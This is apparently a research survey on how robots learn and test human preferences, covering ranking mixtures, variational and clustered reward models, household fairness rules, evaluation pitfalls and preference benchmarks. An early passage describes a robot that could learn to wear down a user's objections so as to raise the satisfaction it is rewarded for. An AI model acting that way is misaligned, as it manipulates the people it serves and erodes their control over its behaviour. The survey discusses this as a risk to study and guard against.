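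People seem to get used to a robot early. In *A long-term Human-Robot Proxemic study*, the distance at which people wanted a robot to stop changed mostly in the first two sessions and then stayed fairly steady for four weeks. Some participants temporarily wanted it further away, apparently after it had malfunctioned. This suggests treating answers from the first two sessions as provisional and asking again after a fault. The robot's behaviour during those sessions may matter too. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users*, Howell, Kolb and colleagues (2023) found that first-time users were more comfortable, and their comfort fluctuated less, when the robot's workspace overlapped less with their own. The arm's speed and how clearly its motion showed its aim had no significant effect.

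General opinions of a robot take longer to settle. In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, researchers placed 70 social robots in homes for up to six months. Users' evaluations fell at first and rose later. A fall in praise during the early weeks may therefore reflect fading novelty rather than a change in how the user wants the work done.

A robot can also cause a person's preferences to drift. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning by giving the person several possible reward functions and letting the system's actions affect which one she holds. For example, a robot that passes half a metre from a user may annoy her in the first week and go unnoticed by the fourth, so the same behaviour is bad under her earlier reward function but acceptable under her later one. If the designer rewards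 the robot for her satisfaction at the end of the month, it could learn to wear down her objections. The paper shows that existing alignment methods can create incentives for such questionable influence. A cautious designer can have the robot keep its original distance until the user asks it to come closer.

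## Modelling disagreement between people and within one person

A household robot may get its answers from several people, or from one person whose preferences change for reasons its sensors do not detect. Grouping the answers by person solves only part of this problem, because it leaves few answers for each person and does not account for changes within one person. For example, a driver who is usually timid may drive aggressively when she is late for work.

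The designer can deal with such answers in several ways:

| Option | What the robot learns | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all the answers | One reward function | Every answer counts, and there is one policy to test | It may suit nobody if people disagree |
| Model each user separately | One reward function per user | It can fit anyone | Each user has to supply all the answers |
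| Sort answers into types | A few reward functions and how common each is | The robot needn't know who answered | The designer has to guess the number of types |
| Learn a hidden variable | One reward function that takes a description of the user as an input | New users need few answers, and people can fall between types | Training needs many users |
| Learn representative rewards | A few reward functions, with each user assigned to one | Similar users share answers, and there are few policies to test | Unusual users fit badly |

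Pooling makes sense if people mostly agree, which Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera investigated in 2026. People demonstrated household tasks to a robot arm, then used a graphical interface to find the motion they liked best. The first study, with 10 people, checked the choice of criteria. In the second, 20 people explored their preferences on several tasks. Preferences varied by user and task, although people generally wanted smooth motion.

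The preferred smoothness also differed significantly between tasks, according to the publisher's news release, ELSP's *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*. How someone wanted the robot to put a dish in the dishwasher didn't predict how they wanted it to close the door. People also wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved in their own demonstrations. The tasks were short and used a single arm, and 20 people are too few to show how many types of user exist. But the results suggest it is reasonable to start with smooth motion as the default and learn the rest for each person and task. The kitchen study with hot stoves and sharp utensils also found common patterns with individual exceptions.

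### A banana and three shelves

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, so the robot may knock other fruit off. The top shelf has some space but usually holds cooked meals. The bottom shelf has plenty of space but holds toys. People can reasonably disagree about where the banana should go.

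Suppose the robot asks members of a household to compare two shelves at a time, without recording who answers. In one household, half the answers come from someone who ranks the shelves top, middle, bottom, from best to worst, and half from someone who ranks them bottom, middle, top. Each shelf then beats each other shelf 50% of the time. The same happens in a household where one person ranks them top, bottom, middle and the other ranks them middle, bottom, top, and in one where everybody answers at random. The robot should behave differently in these three homes, but it can't tell them apart however many comparisons it collects.

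The robot can tell the households apart if it asks for a ranking of all three shelves. The first household gives only two of the six possible orders, the second gives two others, and the third gives all six equally often. Rankings work because each one contains several comparisons that reflect one person's wishes at one moment. A ranking of six trajectories, for example, contains 15 comparisons.

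### A mixture of ranking models

Myers and colleagues model a ranking as a series of choices. A person picks her favourite trajectory according to the usual exponential formula, then her favourite among those that remain, and so on. Statisticians call this the Plackett-Luce model, and for two trajectories it is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. In the mixture, each ranking comes from one of $M$ reward functions, and $\alpha_m$ is the share that comes from function $R_m$. If a person ranks trajectories $\xi_1$ to $\xi_K$ in that order, the probability of her answer is

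$$P(\xi_1 \succ \dots \succ \xi_K) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R_m(\xi_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{R_m(\xi_j)}}.$$

Suppose a woman gives the top, middle and bottom shelves rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a man gives them 0, 1 and 2, and each provides half the rankings. The woman has a 0.67 × 0.73 = 49% chance of ranking the shelves top, middle, bottom, and the man has a 0.09 × 0.27 = 2% chance. If the robot receives this ranking, there is a 95% chance that it came from the woman. In practice, the robot has to learn the rewards and each person's share of the rankings at the same time, so it keeps a probability distribution over both and updates it after each ranking.

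How long the rankings need to be depends on the number of groups. Myers and colleagues adapt a theorem by Zhao, Piech and Xia to show that rankings of $K$ trajectories are enough to identify $M$ reward functions if

$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor !$$

That is, the theorem covers as many groups as you get by subtracting 2 from the length of the ranking, halving the result, rounding down and taking the factorial. Rankings of six are enough for two groups, rankings of eight for six groups, and rankings of ten for 24. Given unlimited rankings from people who follow the model, the robot will find the correct shares and the correct differences in reward. Shorter rankings may also work, since the theorem doesn't show that these lengths are necessary. In one simulation, Myers and colleagues learned five reward functions well from rankings of six.

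### Choosing what to rank

Ranking six videos takes effort, so the robot should choose them carefully. Myers and colleagues have it pick the set with the highest expected information gain, which extends the rule Bıyık and colleagues used for comparisons. Six trajectories can be ranked in 720 orders, so the robot estimates the gain by drawing 100 candidate models from its current belief and simulating a ranking under each.

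In one simulation, 100 pairs of simulated people with randomly drawn reward functions answered 15 ranking questions per pair. The error of a model with two reward functions fell with more answers. The median error of a model with one reward function stayed roughly constant, and its average error rose, mostly because of pairs who wanted very different things. More data can't fix this, since the best single set of weights is halfway between the two people's weights and is wrong for both.

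Myers and colleagues then ran two studies with people. In the first, 24 participants ranked runs of a simulated moon lander. To imitate one person with two aims, they were told before each ranking to favour either a soft landing or staying in the air as long as possible. The learning algorithm wasn't given this instruction. In the second, 26 participants worked in pairs and ranked videos of a real arm putting the banana on a shelf. They followed their own preferences, and one of the two was picked at random to answer each question.

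The robot needed about 35% less data with well-chosen questions than with random ones in the lander study, and about 10% less in the shelf study. Myers and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction to the shelf task being easier.

These savings show that the questions were good, but not that two reward functions were needed to model people. Myers and colleagues also compared the mixture with a simple single-reward baseline, using the average log-likelihood of participants' held-out rankings. A model that treated all 720 orders as equally likely would score −6.58.

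| Study | Single-reward baseline | Two reward functions | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, with two assigned goals | −8.23 | −5.91 | below 0.001 |
| Shelves, with people's own preferences | −5.21 | −4.70 | 0.11 |

In the lander study, the baseline did worse than guessing, but the researchers had assigned participants two very different goals. When people expressed their own preferences, the mixture's advantage wasn't statistically significant. Some pairs may have agreed about the banana, and 13 pairs is a small sample.

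The designer has to choose the number of reward functions in advance. Myers and colleagues suggest fitting the model with several numbers and comparing the results. In a simulation with five true reward functions, they tried models with one, three, five and seven. The models with five and seven worked best, and only the model with one was significantly worse, so it is safer to overestimate the number than to assume that everyone shares one reward function.

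After fitting a mixture, the robot still has to find out which reward function applies right now, but this takes far fewer questions than learning a reward function from scratch. If it knows the two reward functions in the shelf example and someone picks the top shelf over the bottom one, it can be 88% sure from that one answer that she has the first.

### A hidden variable for each user

If the robot knows which answers came from the same user, it can use ordinary comparisons instead of rankings. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, build on this. Their method, VPL, describes each user by a short list of numbers, $z$, which nobody observes or defines in advance. It works as follows:

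1. Collect a batch of comparisons from each of many users, and keep each batch together. The method needs no names, ages or other personal details.
2. Feed one user's batch into an encoder, a neural network that outputs a normal distribution for $z$. The centre of the distribution is the best guess about the user, and its width shows how uncertain that guess is.
3. Draw a value of $z$ from this distribution and give it to a second network, which scores states for a user of that kind. The Bradley-Terry model turns the scores into predicted answers.
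4. Train both networks together to predict people's actual answers.
5. Train a policy that takes $z$ as an input, just as a weight-conditioned policy takes weights.
6. For a new user, ask a few questions, run the answers through the encoder and give the resulting $z$ to the policy. Neither network needs retraining.

In step 4, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(\text{answers} \mid z)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{answers}) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

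The first term is higher when the networks predict the answers well. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution $q$ is from $p$, the distribution assumed for a user who hasn't answered anything. This penalty discourages the encoder from memorising each user's answers.

Suppose $z$ is a single number, and the reward is $z$ for the top shelf and $-z$ for the bottom one. Before the user chooses, $z$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the robot predicts a 50% chance for each shelf. If she picks the top shelf once, Bayes' rule raises the average of $z$ to 0.6 and the predicted chance that she picks it again to 70%. The encoder learns to approximate this calculation when $z$ contains many numbers and the designer doesn't know what they stand for.

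Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the network may learn rewards on very different scales for different users. This makes it harder to train one policy that serves them all. Poddar and colleagues address this with a form of pairwise classification that keeps the rewards within bounds.

In three simulated robot environments, VPL modelled users' rewards accurately and improved the robot's performance. Policies trained on a single reward function didn't do what any of the groups wanted. On language tasks, VPL's reward predictions were 10 to 25% better than those of existing methods. Because the encoder also outputs its uncertainty, the robot can choose questions that reduce that uncertainty and so needs significantly fewer answers from a new user.

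### When the hidden variable carries no information

VPL can turn back into a single-reward model, so that the robot follows the majority while appearing to personalise. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder sometimes gives nearly the same distribution for every user. The penalty in the training objective is lowest when this happens. If the reward network is powerful enough to predict most answers without $z$, training does little to make $z$ informative.

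Kim and Kim tested VPL with language models. It clearly separated two types of user on a simple set of preferences about pets, but the types merged on more complex data. Even on the pet data, it worked with one language model but failed with a larger one.

Kim and Kim also devised a test that a robot designer could use. It reverses every choice in one user's answers, which simulates a second person who disagrees with the first about everything, and runs both sets through the encoder. The two averages for $z$ had opposite signs when the encoder was working and were the same when it had failed. Kim and Kim added this mirror-image property to the training objective and made two changes to the networks. They report that the failure then became less common and predictions improved.

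Other researchers have extended the approach. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) derives a normal distribution from each answer and multiplies them, so four equally informative answers leave half the spread that one would. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) combines VPL with federated learning, which keeps each user's data on their own device. This would suit home robots, since they record the inside of people's houses.

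### A few rewards for many users

Someone has to check that a robot is safe under every policy it may run, which is difficult if each user has a different one. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of powered exoskeletons, whose medical versions need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation in the United States. The paper's method, PREC, therefore learns a small number of reward functions, and the manufacturer decides how many.

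In PREC, users watch short clips of movement and label each one good or bad. PREC first trains a network on everyone's clips, without the labels, to predict how the robot's state will change from one step to the next, so mistakes in the labels don't affect how the network represents movement. It then freezes this network and adds a small reward network for each group. It assigns each user to the group whose reward network best explains that user's labels, retrains each reward network on its group's labels, and repeats both steps eight times. Finally, it trains one policy per group.

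A few labels are often enough to tell which reward network best fits a user, even if she hasn't seen the same clips as anyone else. If one network gives each of her labels a probability of 70% and another gives each 50%, ten labels are 29 times as likely under the first.

Training can become unstable when a group has very few members, so Kim and colleagues give each user's labels a weight of 1 in their own group and 0.05 in every other group. However, this lets outsiders strongly influence a small group's training. If 2 of 30 users form a group, the other 28 have a combined weight of 1.4 against the pair's 2, so about 41% of the training weight comes from people with different preferences.

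Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 scripted users in four simulated walking and running tasks. Each user gave different weights to three features, such as energy use and steadiness. The researchers measured how well each method grouped users with similar preferences using a silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated groups and around 0 for overlapping ones.

| Number of groups | PREC | Best competitor |
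|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Unlike PREC, the best competing methods were given the three features that mattered. But they estimated each user's preferences separately before grouping users, which is unreliable with 50 labels per user. PREC shares labels within each group while it is still assigning users to groups.

The researchers then compared the resulting policies by users' average satisfaction, the average among the least satisfied 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls when satisfaction is unequal. PREC with three or five groups generally did best on all three measures, including when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. VPL did worse, probably because 50 or 100 labels were too few to determine each user's $z$. Kim and colleagues had adapted VPL to use good and bad labels instead of comparisons, so they didn't test the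 original method.

On a one-legged hopping robot, PREC clearly beat both pooling and separate models when each user gave 10 to 50 labels. With 500 labels each, separate models had the highest average and geometric mean, but a user at home is much more likely to give 50 labels than 500.

Representative rewards still leave some people badly served. On the four-legged robot, average satisfaction with PREC was 0.47 out of 1, but only 0.17 among the worst-off 30%. Small differences in these results also warrant some caution, because the reported geometric mean for one stripped-down version of PREC (0.421) is higher than the ordinary mean (0.413), which is mathematically impossible. No real people took part, and Kim and colleagues name testing with real users and physical robots as their next step.

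### People who differ in more than their weights

A mixture of weighted sums assumes that everyone wants either more or less of each feature, and that people differ only in how much they care. But one person may want the arm to move as slowly as possible, while another wants a medium speed. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, compared three reward structures that handle this differently:

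- The first has only weights, so it can represent "more" or "less" of a feature.
- The second also learns a target value for each feature. Its contribution is $e^{-|\text{target} - \text{value}|}$ times a weight, which is highest when the value hits the target.
- The third, a grid, learns weights for being close to the minimum, middle or maximum of each feature.

Callaghan tested every combination of teacher and robot in a simulated pizza-topping task. The robot asked 20 questions, choosing whether to request demonstrations, corrections, comparisons or good-or-bad judgements. The table shows how closely the robot's final pizza matched the teacher's ideal, averaged over ten sessions.

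| Teacher's structure | Robot with weights only | Robot with weights and targets | Robot with a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.630 |
| Weights and targets | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.803 |
| Grid | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.999 |

The robot usually learned best when its preference model had the same structure as the teacher's preferences. For the teacher with targets, weights alone did slightly better, but the difference was small compared with the variation between sessions. The grid worked very well for a teacher whose preferences matched its structure and poorly for the others, so it is a risky choice when the designer doesn't know how a person's preferences are structured.

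Eleven people then taught two of the robots, one with weights only and one that also had targets. Both learned the pizza task well. On the lunar lander, the robot with targets did better, and the one with weights only got worse during the session, although simulations had shown little difference. For the pizza task, 8 of the 11 people at least somewhat agreed that the robot with weights only had learned, compared with 6 for the robot with targets. Callaghan had given participants a pizza to aim for, so the study doesn't show which structure fits people's own tastes.

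A designer can often get the benefit of targets while keeping the model a weighted sum. In the shelf study, Myers and colleagues included both speed $y$ and $y(1-y)$ as features, each with its own weight. With weights of −0.4 and 2, respectively, the reward is highest at a speed of 0.4. Different weights can represent people who prefer different speeds, but the model needs one extra weight per feature.

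### What averaging does to the smaller group

Comparisons show which option a person prefers but are a poor guide to how strongly she prefers it, so pooling comparisons from many people doesn't average what they want. If a majority slightly prefers an outcome that severely harms a minority, a reward function learned in the usual way will ignore the minority. Poddar and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem.

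Suppose four people share a house, and the robot asks each of them whether it should vacuum in the afternoon. Three favour it by a reward difference of 1. The fourth, who works nights and sleeps in the afternoon, opposes it by 4. The total is 3 − 4 = −1, so the robot should vacuum later if everyone's rewards count equally. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the three say yes 73% of the time and the fourth says yes 2% of the time. If the robot pools their answers equally, 55% are yes, and it infers a reward difference of +0.2 in favour of vacuuming. Even if the fourth person opposed it by 40, her rate of yes answers could only fall from 2% to about 0%.

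A robot that learns a separate reward function for each person may assign an outcome a reward of 4 for one person and 1 for another. It can't be sure that the first person cares four times as much, because someone who feels strongly and someone who just answers consistently can give the same answers. The designer can put everyone's rewards on a common scale, for example from 0 for the worst available option to 1 for the best. This gives each person equal influence but discards real differences in how much is at stake. Asking people how strongly they feel preserves those differences, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate.

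Pooling can sometimes serve the worst-off users well. In Kim and colleagues' hopping task, the pooled policy was the best or nearly the best for the worst-off 30% when users gave few labels. This advantage disappeared as labels accumulated, falling sharply between 100 and 500 labels per user.

### When two people want different things at once

Most of these methods assume that the robot serves one person at a time. It can put a banana on the top shelf when it helps one person put the shopping away, and on the bottom shelf when it helps another. But some decisions affect everyone in the house, such as whether to vacuum this afternoon, and knowing everyone's reward function doesn't tell the robot whose wishes should prevail.

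It should first look for an option that avoids the conflict, such as vacuuming after the sleeper wakes up. If there isn't one, the designer needs a rule for combining people's scores, just as she needs one for combining speed and comfort. Suppose the floor has to be clean by evening, and the housemates score the robot's options from 0 to 1:

| Option | Each of the three | The sleeper | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
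|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum at full power | 1 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.1 |
| Vacuum in quiet mode | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.4 |
| Clean only the far rooms | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Full power has the highest average score, quiet mode has the highest geometric mean, and cleaning only the far rooms has the highest minimum. Harsanyi's theorem supports using the average, or at least a weighted sum, but the same person can then lose every day. Maximising the minimum protects her, but here it lowers each of the other three scores by 0.25, compared with quiet mode, to raise hers by 0.05. The geometric mean is a reasonable default for a household because it penalises very low scores heavily while still taking everyone else's scores into account.

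A robot can also learn a policy under such a rule directly. *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, 2026) learns a list of rewards from comparisons and trains the policy to maximise a welfare function, which balances the total reward against how evenly it is shared. In experiments with simulated teachers, the policies were efficient and fair, even when the teachers made mistakes. The list can contain one reward for each person.

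When the same conflict comes up repeatedly, people can take turns. As with the wheelchair that alternates between fast and gentle trips, this can give everyone a better average than a daily compromise. Taking turns works for choices like which room to clean first, but not for someone who is frightened whenever the arm passes close to her, because keeping the arm away one day doesn't make up for frightening her the day before. Her minimum distance should be a constraint, and the housemates can take turns over the rest.

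## Testing whether a richer model serves the user better

A richer preference model costs extra questions, extra training and extra safety checks. To find out whether it is worth them, a designer can build two robots that differ only in the preference model, one with a single reward function and one with the added structure. A sensible test plan starts with the cheapest steps:

1. Before collecting any data, write down what result would justify the richer model, such as two thirds of users preferring its behaviour.
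2. Try both models on several kinds of simulated user, including some that neither model can represent.
3. Collect the same number of real answers for each model, and have both predict the answers of new people in new situations.
4. Let participants compare the two robots without knowing which is which.
5. Check that both robots still do the original task and stay within their safety limits.

### Four measures and what each misses

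| Measure | How to take it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-likelihood of held-out answers | Whether the robot acts well on what it learned |
| Behaviour | Task success, collisions, distances, time taken | Whether the user wanted the task done that way |
| Ratings | Blind comparisons and rating scales | Rare dangers, and problems that appear after weeks of use |
| Effort | Minutes, number of questions, people who give up | Whether the effort improved anything |

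These measures often disagree. Wilde and colleagues' slider, for example, improved prediction but not people's ratings of the behaviour.

Task success is also a coarse measure. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs in which a robot put cream cheese in a basket. In one it moved smoothly, and in the other it missed its first grasp and retried. Both count as successes, though most people would prefer the first.

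*ROOT* (2026) provides a good template for blind comparisons. Raters see two videos labelled A and B in random order, and may answer that there is no clear distinction. The paper calculates the preference from the remaining answers. A designer should report the ties as well. If 12 of 50 raters prefer the richer model, 4 prefer the simpler one and 34 see no difference, the richer model wins 75% of the decided votes, but most raters didn't notice any improvement.

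Users should rate a robot's questions separately from its behaviour. In a driving study, *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) asked people whether the car's questions were well timed and offered reasonable options, and separately whether it drove the way they wanted. Otherwise, a robot could earn a high rating for asking sensible questions even if its driving did not improve.

### Giving both models the same number of answers

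For a fair comparison, the single-function baseline must get as many answers as the richer model. Five behaviours make 10 pairs, so asking about five criteria for each pair, as in the driving study of Blackwell winners, takes 50 questions. A baseline that gets only 10 answers, one per pair, may do worse just because it had less data.

Suppose a user picks the better of two behaviours 73% of the time. If the robot asks about a pair once, it has a 73% chance of learning the right order. If it asks five times and takes the majority answer, the chance rises to 87%, even if its preference model has no separate criteria. Real people remember their answers, so it's better to use the extra questions to compare new behaviours. With 50 questions, the robot can ask about all 45 pairs of ten behaviours and use the other five to check consistency.

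The designer can also compare the models using the same amount of the user's time. If each video lasts 10 seconds and each answer takes 5, five questions about one pair take 45 seconds, while one overall question takes 25. The 50 questions about criteria then take 7.5 minutes, as long as 18 overall comparisons. The designer should test the baseline with both 18 and 50 answers. If the richer model beats the baseline with 18 answers but not with 50, it saves the user viewing time but doesn't learn more from each answer.

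The budget should also include any questions asked in advance, such as those used to calibrate features. Both models should get the same amount of tuning.

### Simulated users who fit the model too well

Testing with simulated users takes little effort, but it's easy to make the test circular. The designer draws random weights, generates answers with the Bradley-Terry model, and then fits a Bradley-Terry model with the same features. If this succeeds, the designer learns that the software works and how many answers it needs if people behave as the model assumes, but not whether they do.

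In *From Weights to Words* (2026), each synthetic participant has a list of preferences over the same dimensions as the learner's model and answers with Bradley-Terry noise. The paper reasonably uses these simulations to complement experiments with people. *SPEAR* (2026) criticises a related practice, the use of scripted teachers that read the true reward, as unrealistic.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences with the benchmark's reward on two datasets for a simulated robot hand handling a pen. People contradicted the reward 60% of the time on one dataset and 55% on the other. The paper treats this as noise, but random answers would contradict the reward only half the time, so people may have been judging something that the reward leaves out.

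The pattern of mistakes matters as well as their number. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated teachers who made more mistakes in particular situations, such as when two runs looked alike. They tested RIME, a method that filters out wrong answers on the assumption that mistakes are random. With 40% wrong answers, a simulated running robot scored 309 when the mistakes were random and almost 0 when they were concentrated on similar runs that the learner was also unsure about. For a walking robot, mistakes on similar runs did less damage than random ones (a score of 360 against 120). No user can see what the learner is unsure about, so the near-zero score comes from a stress test rather than a realistic model of a user.

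Varying the mistakes still leaves the structure of the preferences untouched. Kim and colleagues drew each corrupted label at random from five types of error, but all their simulated users still judged runs by weights on the same three features. A designer needs users with different structures, for example:

- one with an ordinary weighted sum;
- one who judges a run by its worst aspect;
- one who cares about the stove only when it's hot;
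- one who cares about something missing from the feature list.

A researcher should test every model on every user, as Callaghan did with pizza toppings. A richer model should beat the baseline for other users besides the one it was designed for, and do at most slightly worse than the baseline for the user whose preferences follow a weighted sum.

A language model can also play the user. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answers a robot's questions from a written profile and expresses no strong preference about anything else. In a second version, the simulated user contradicts the profile. These simulations test whether the robot can find the preferences in the profile and cope with bad answers, but they don't cover the preferences real users have that nobody wrote down.

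Testing on held-out data can also be circular if the designer splits answers at random. The same person and the same kitchen then appear in both halves, so a model can do well by memorising them. She should instead hold out all the answers from some people and some situations. For instance, she can train the model with the stove cold and at full heat, then test it at half heat in another kitchen. Each new person can answer a few questions before the model predicts the rest of their answers.

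Finally, the robot designer should confirm the result with real participants. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chat models, runs the same experiment with people and with simulated versions of them based on their profiles. The designer could do the same and check whether both groups favour the same preference model.

### What 12 to 50 people can show

Suppose 70% of all users would prefer the richer model. Each participant tries both robots and picks one, and the designer uses a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level.

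| Participants | Votes needed for a significant result | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 15 | 42% |
| 50 | 33 | 78% |

A study with 12 people would miss this preference three times out of four, so a non-significant result wouldn't mean that the richer model was useless. Ratings provide more information than votes. If each person rates both robots, a study with 12 people has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, and one with 50 people has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4. This is why the kitchen study could find a clear benefit with 12 people, as their ratings nearly doubled, while the shelf-ranking study's 13 pairs left the value of a second reward function uncertain.

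Asking each person more questions doesn't make up for having few people. If 12 participants give 100 answers each, the designer still has only 12 people, and she has to treat the person as the unit of analysis.

Small samples can also miss unusual users. If 10% of users have a distinct kind of preference, a group of 12 has a 28% chance of including none of them. A group of 50 will almost certainly include some, but on average only five, which is too few to learn much about what they want.

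### How current robot policies handle preferences

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These robots can receive a preference as a sentence, with no explicit reward function. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, built a benchmark that scores whether such a robot completes a task separately from whether it does so in the way the user asked. It has 312 simulated tasks and 37 individual preferences of three kinds:

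- Motion preferences concern the path, such as moving slowly or keeping away from the stove.
- Skill preferences concern how the robot performs an action, such as picking up a mug by its handle.
- User profiles affect what the robot chooses, such as a dairy product or a red object.

The benchmark tests whether policies follow preferences without special training, whether they can learn preferences from demonstrations, how performance changes with more demonstrations, whether the learning carries over to new layouts and tasks, and what happens when preferences combine or conflict.

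For the first question, the researchers tested six policies. The strongest was π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Preference | π0.5: task success | π0.5: satisfaction | Other five: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | | |
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 4.2–27.6% |
| Skill | 100% | 25.0% | 0–18.3% |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 0–17.7% |

π0.5 nearly always finished the task but mostly ignored how the user wanted it done. Its 25% doesn't mean that it followed the preference on a quarter of runs. Each completed run scores 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for satisfaction, and a failed run scores 0. For motion and skill preferences, π0.5's satisfaction is exactly a quarter of its task success, as it would be if every completed run got the lowest mark above zero. The paper also gives π0.5 a combined satisfaction of 37.9%, which is higher than all three of its parts, so the separate figures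 are a safer guide.

Training on demonstrations greatly improved satisfaction on familiar layouts, to 82.5%, but satisfaction was only 28.4% on new ones. Most of that drop came from failing the task, since task success fell from 85.0% to 37.5%. When the robot did finish the task on a new layout, satisfaction still averaged about 76%.

More demonstrations improved performance on new layouts, but handling a new layout and a new task together remained difficult. With the total fixed at 2,250 demonstrations, covering more layouts worked better than giving more demonstrations of each layout. Adding matched demonstrations without a preference also helped, probably because the robot could then separate the preference from the task.

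Combining preferences was harder. After learning two preferences separately, the robot satisfied both in 25% of test runs. When it had learned the two together and one of them alone, it never satisfied the other alone.

When two preferences contradicted each other, satisfaction fell from 63.4% to 47.8%, even though the scoring counted whichever preference the robot satisfied better. The robot didn't consistently favor either one. When a preference conflicted with the task itself, the robot followed the task in 33.3% of runs, the preference in 29.2%, and neither in 37.5%. The benchmark doesn't test whether the robot notices a conflict or asks the user about it, which a household would need it to do.

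Fifteen people rated the plausibility of the preferences at 8.35 out of 10 on average, but the robot tests were all in simulation and involved no users. The designer of a home robot can also separate task success from satisfaction, but she still has to find out whether the preference she gives the robot matches the user's.

### Learning a preference and forgetting the task

A robot can lose its original ability while it adapts. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) call one form of this catastrophic reward forgetting. They took a simulated arm that could close a drawer and used 200 comparisons to teach it to do so from the right. Retraining the whole reward network on those comparisons left high rewards in only a narrow region. The arm learned to avoid the left side, but it might then push the table instead of the drawer. The new answers provide little information about most other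 situations, so retraining can change the rewards there without contradicting any answer.

Their remedy is to freeze the original network and train a small addition to each hidden layer. If $W_0$ holds a layer's original weights and $x$ is its input, the new output is

$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. With the rank of 16 that they used, $B$ and $A$ together contain only 8,192 numbers. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted reward is identical to the original before training begins.

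They also used 100 comparisons to teach a four-legged robot that could already follow a person to stay on one side of that person. In 20 real runs, the robot reached its target position 65% of the time with the small addition and 10% with ordinary retraining. SURF, a method that generates extra labels from the learner's own confident predictions, reached 75%, but had near-collisions on 40% of runs instead of 10%. A simulated teacher supplied the comparisons, so the experiment tests the remedy for forgetting but not whether users like the result.

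With 200 comparisons on the simulated drawer task, the small addition matched the new style less closely than ordinary retraining but did better on the original task. With 400, it did better on both.

A small addition doesn't always prevent forgetting. Li, Tang and colleagues used the same technique on a policy instead of a reward. When they trained it first on ordinary tasks and then on preferences, its success rate on tasks without a preference was only 52.3%. Training on both together raised this to 91.0%, but success with motion preferences was 66.9%, compared with 90.0% after training on preferences alone. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on examples, in both language and simulated robot tasks.

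A designer who still has the original training data can mix it with the new data. Either way, she should repeat the original task tests after every adaptation, because testing only the new preference won't reveal any loss of performance on the original tasks.

### Can a vision-language model answer for people?

How well machine-made labels work depends on the question, but they do fairly well for general judgements about how competently a robot performed. Wang and colleagues had eight vision-language models compare 200 pairs of robot videos, and checked their choices against the majority choice of three people. Agreement averaged 82.9% on one set of simulated tasks and ranged from 88.5% to 93% on another. When the researchers swapped the order of the videos, the models made the same choice 91.5% of the time.

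Accuracy varies greatly with the task. Li, Kethireddy and Das found that one model was wrong on 0.8% of comparisons of a pole balancing on a cart, but on 29.6% when a robot arm had to move a ball into a goal. The smallest model they tried was wrong on about 46% of comparisons in both tasks. Many of the mistakes involved images that looked alike.

In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the labels by judging how far a simulated robot arm had got with its task. Robots trained on these labels opened a drawer on 74% to 92% of runs, depending on the method, compared with 86% for a robot trained on the true reward. On the other two tasks, they did much worse than the robot trained on the true reward. Robots trained with the best method closed a door on 54% of runs, compared with 100%, and pressed a button on 45%, compared with 88%.

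Vision-language judges are particularly weak on fine physical detail. *RoboWorM* (2026) found that they struggled with physics and with consistency between camera views in generated robot videos. LIBERO-PeRM therefore uses vision-language models only for things visible in an image, such as where the hand grips a mug, and measures speed and clearance from the recorded movement.

Preferences about motion are harder to judge than task progress. Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026), in *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, asked vision-language models to pick the path that matched a request such as staying away from a window. The best model overall was right 71.4% of the time for mobile robots and 65.5% for robot arms. That model is older, and newer ones may do better.

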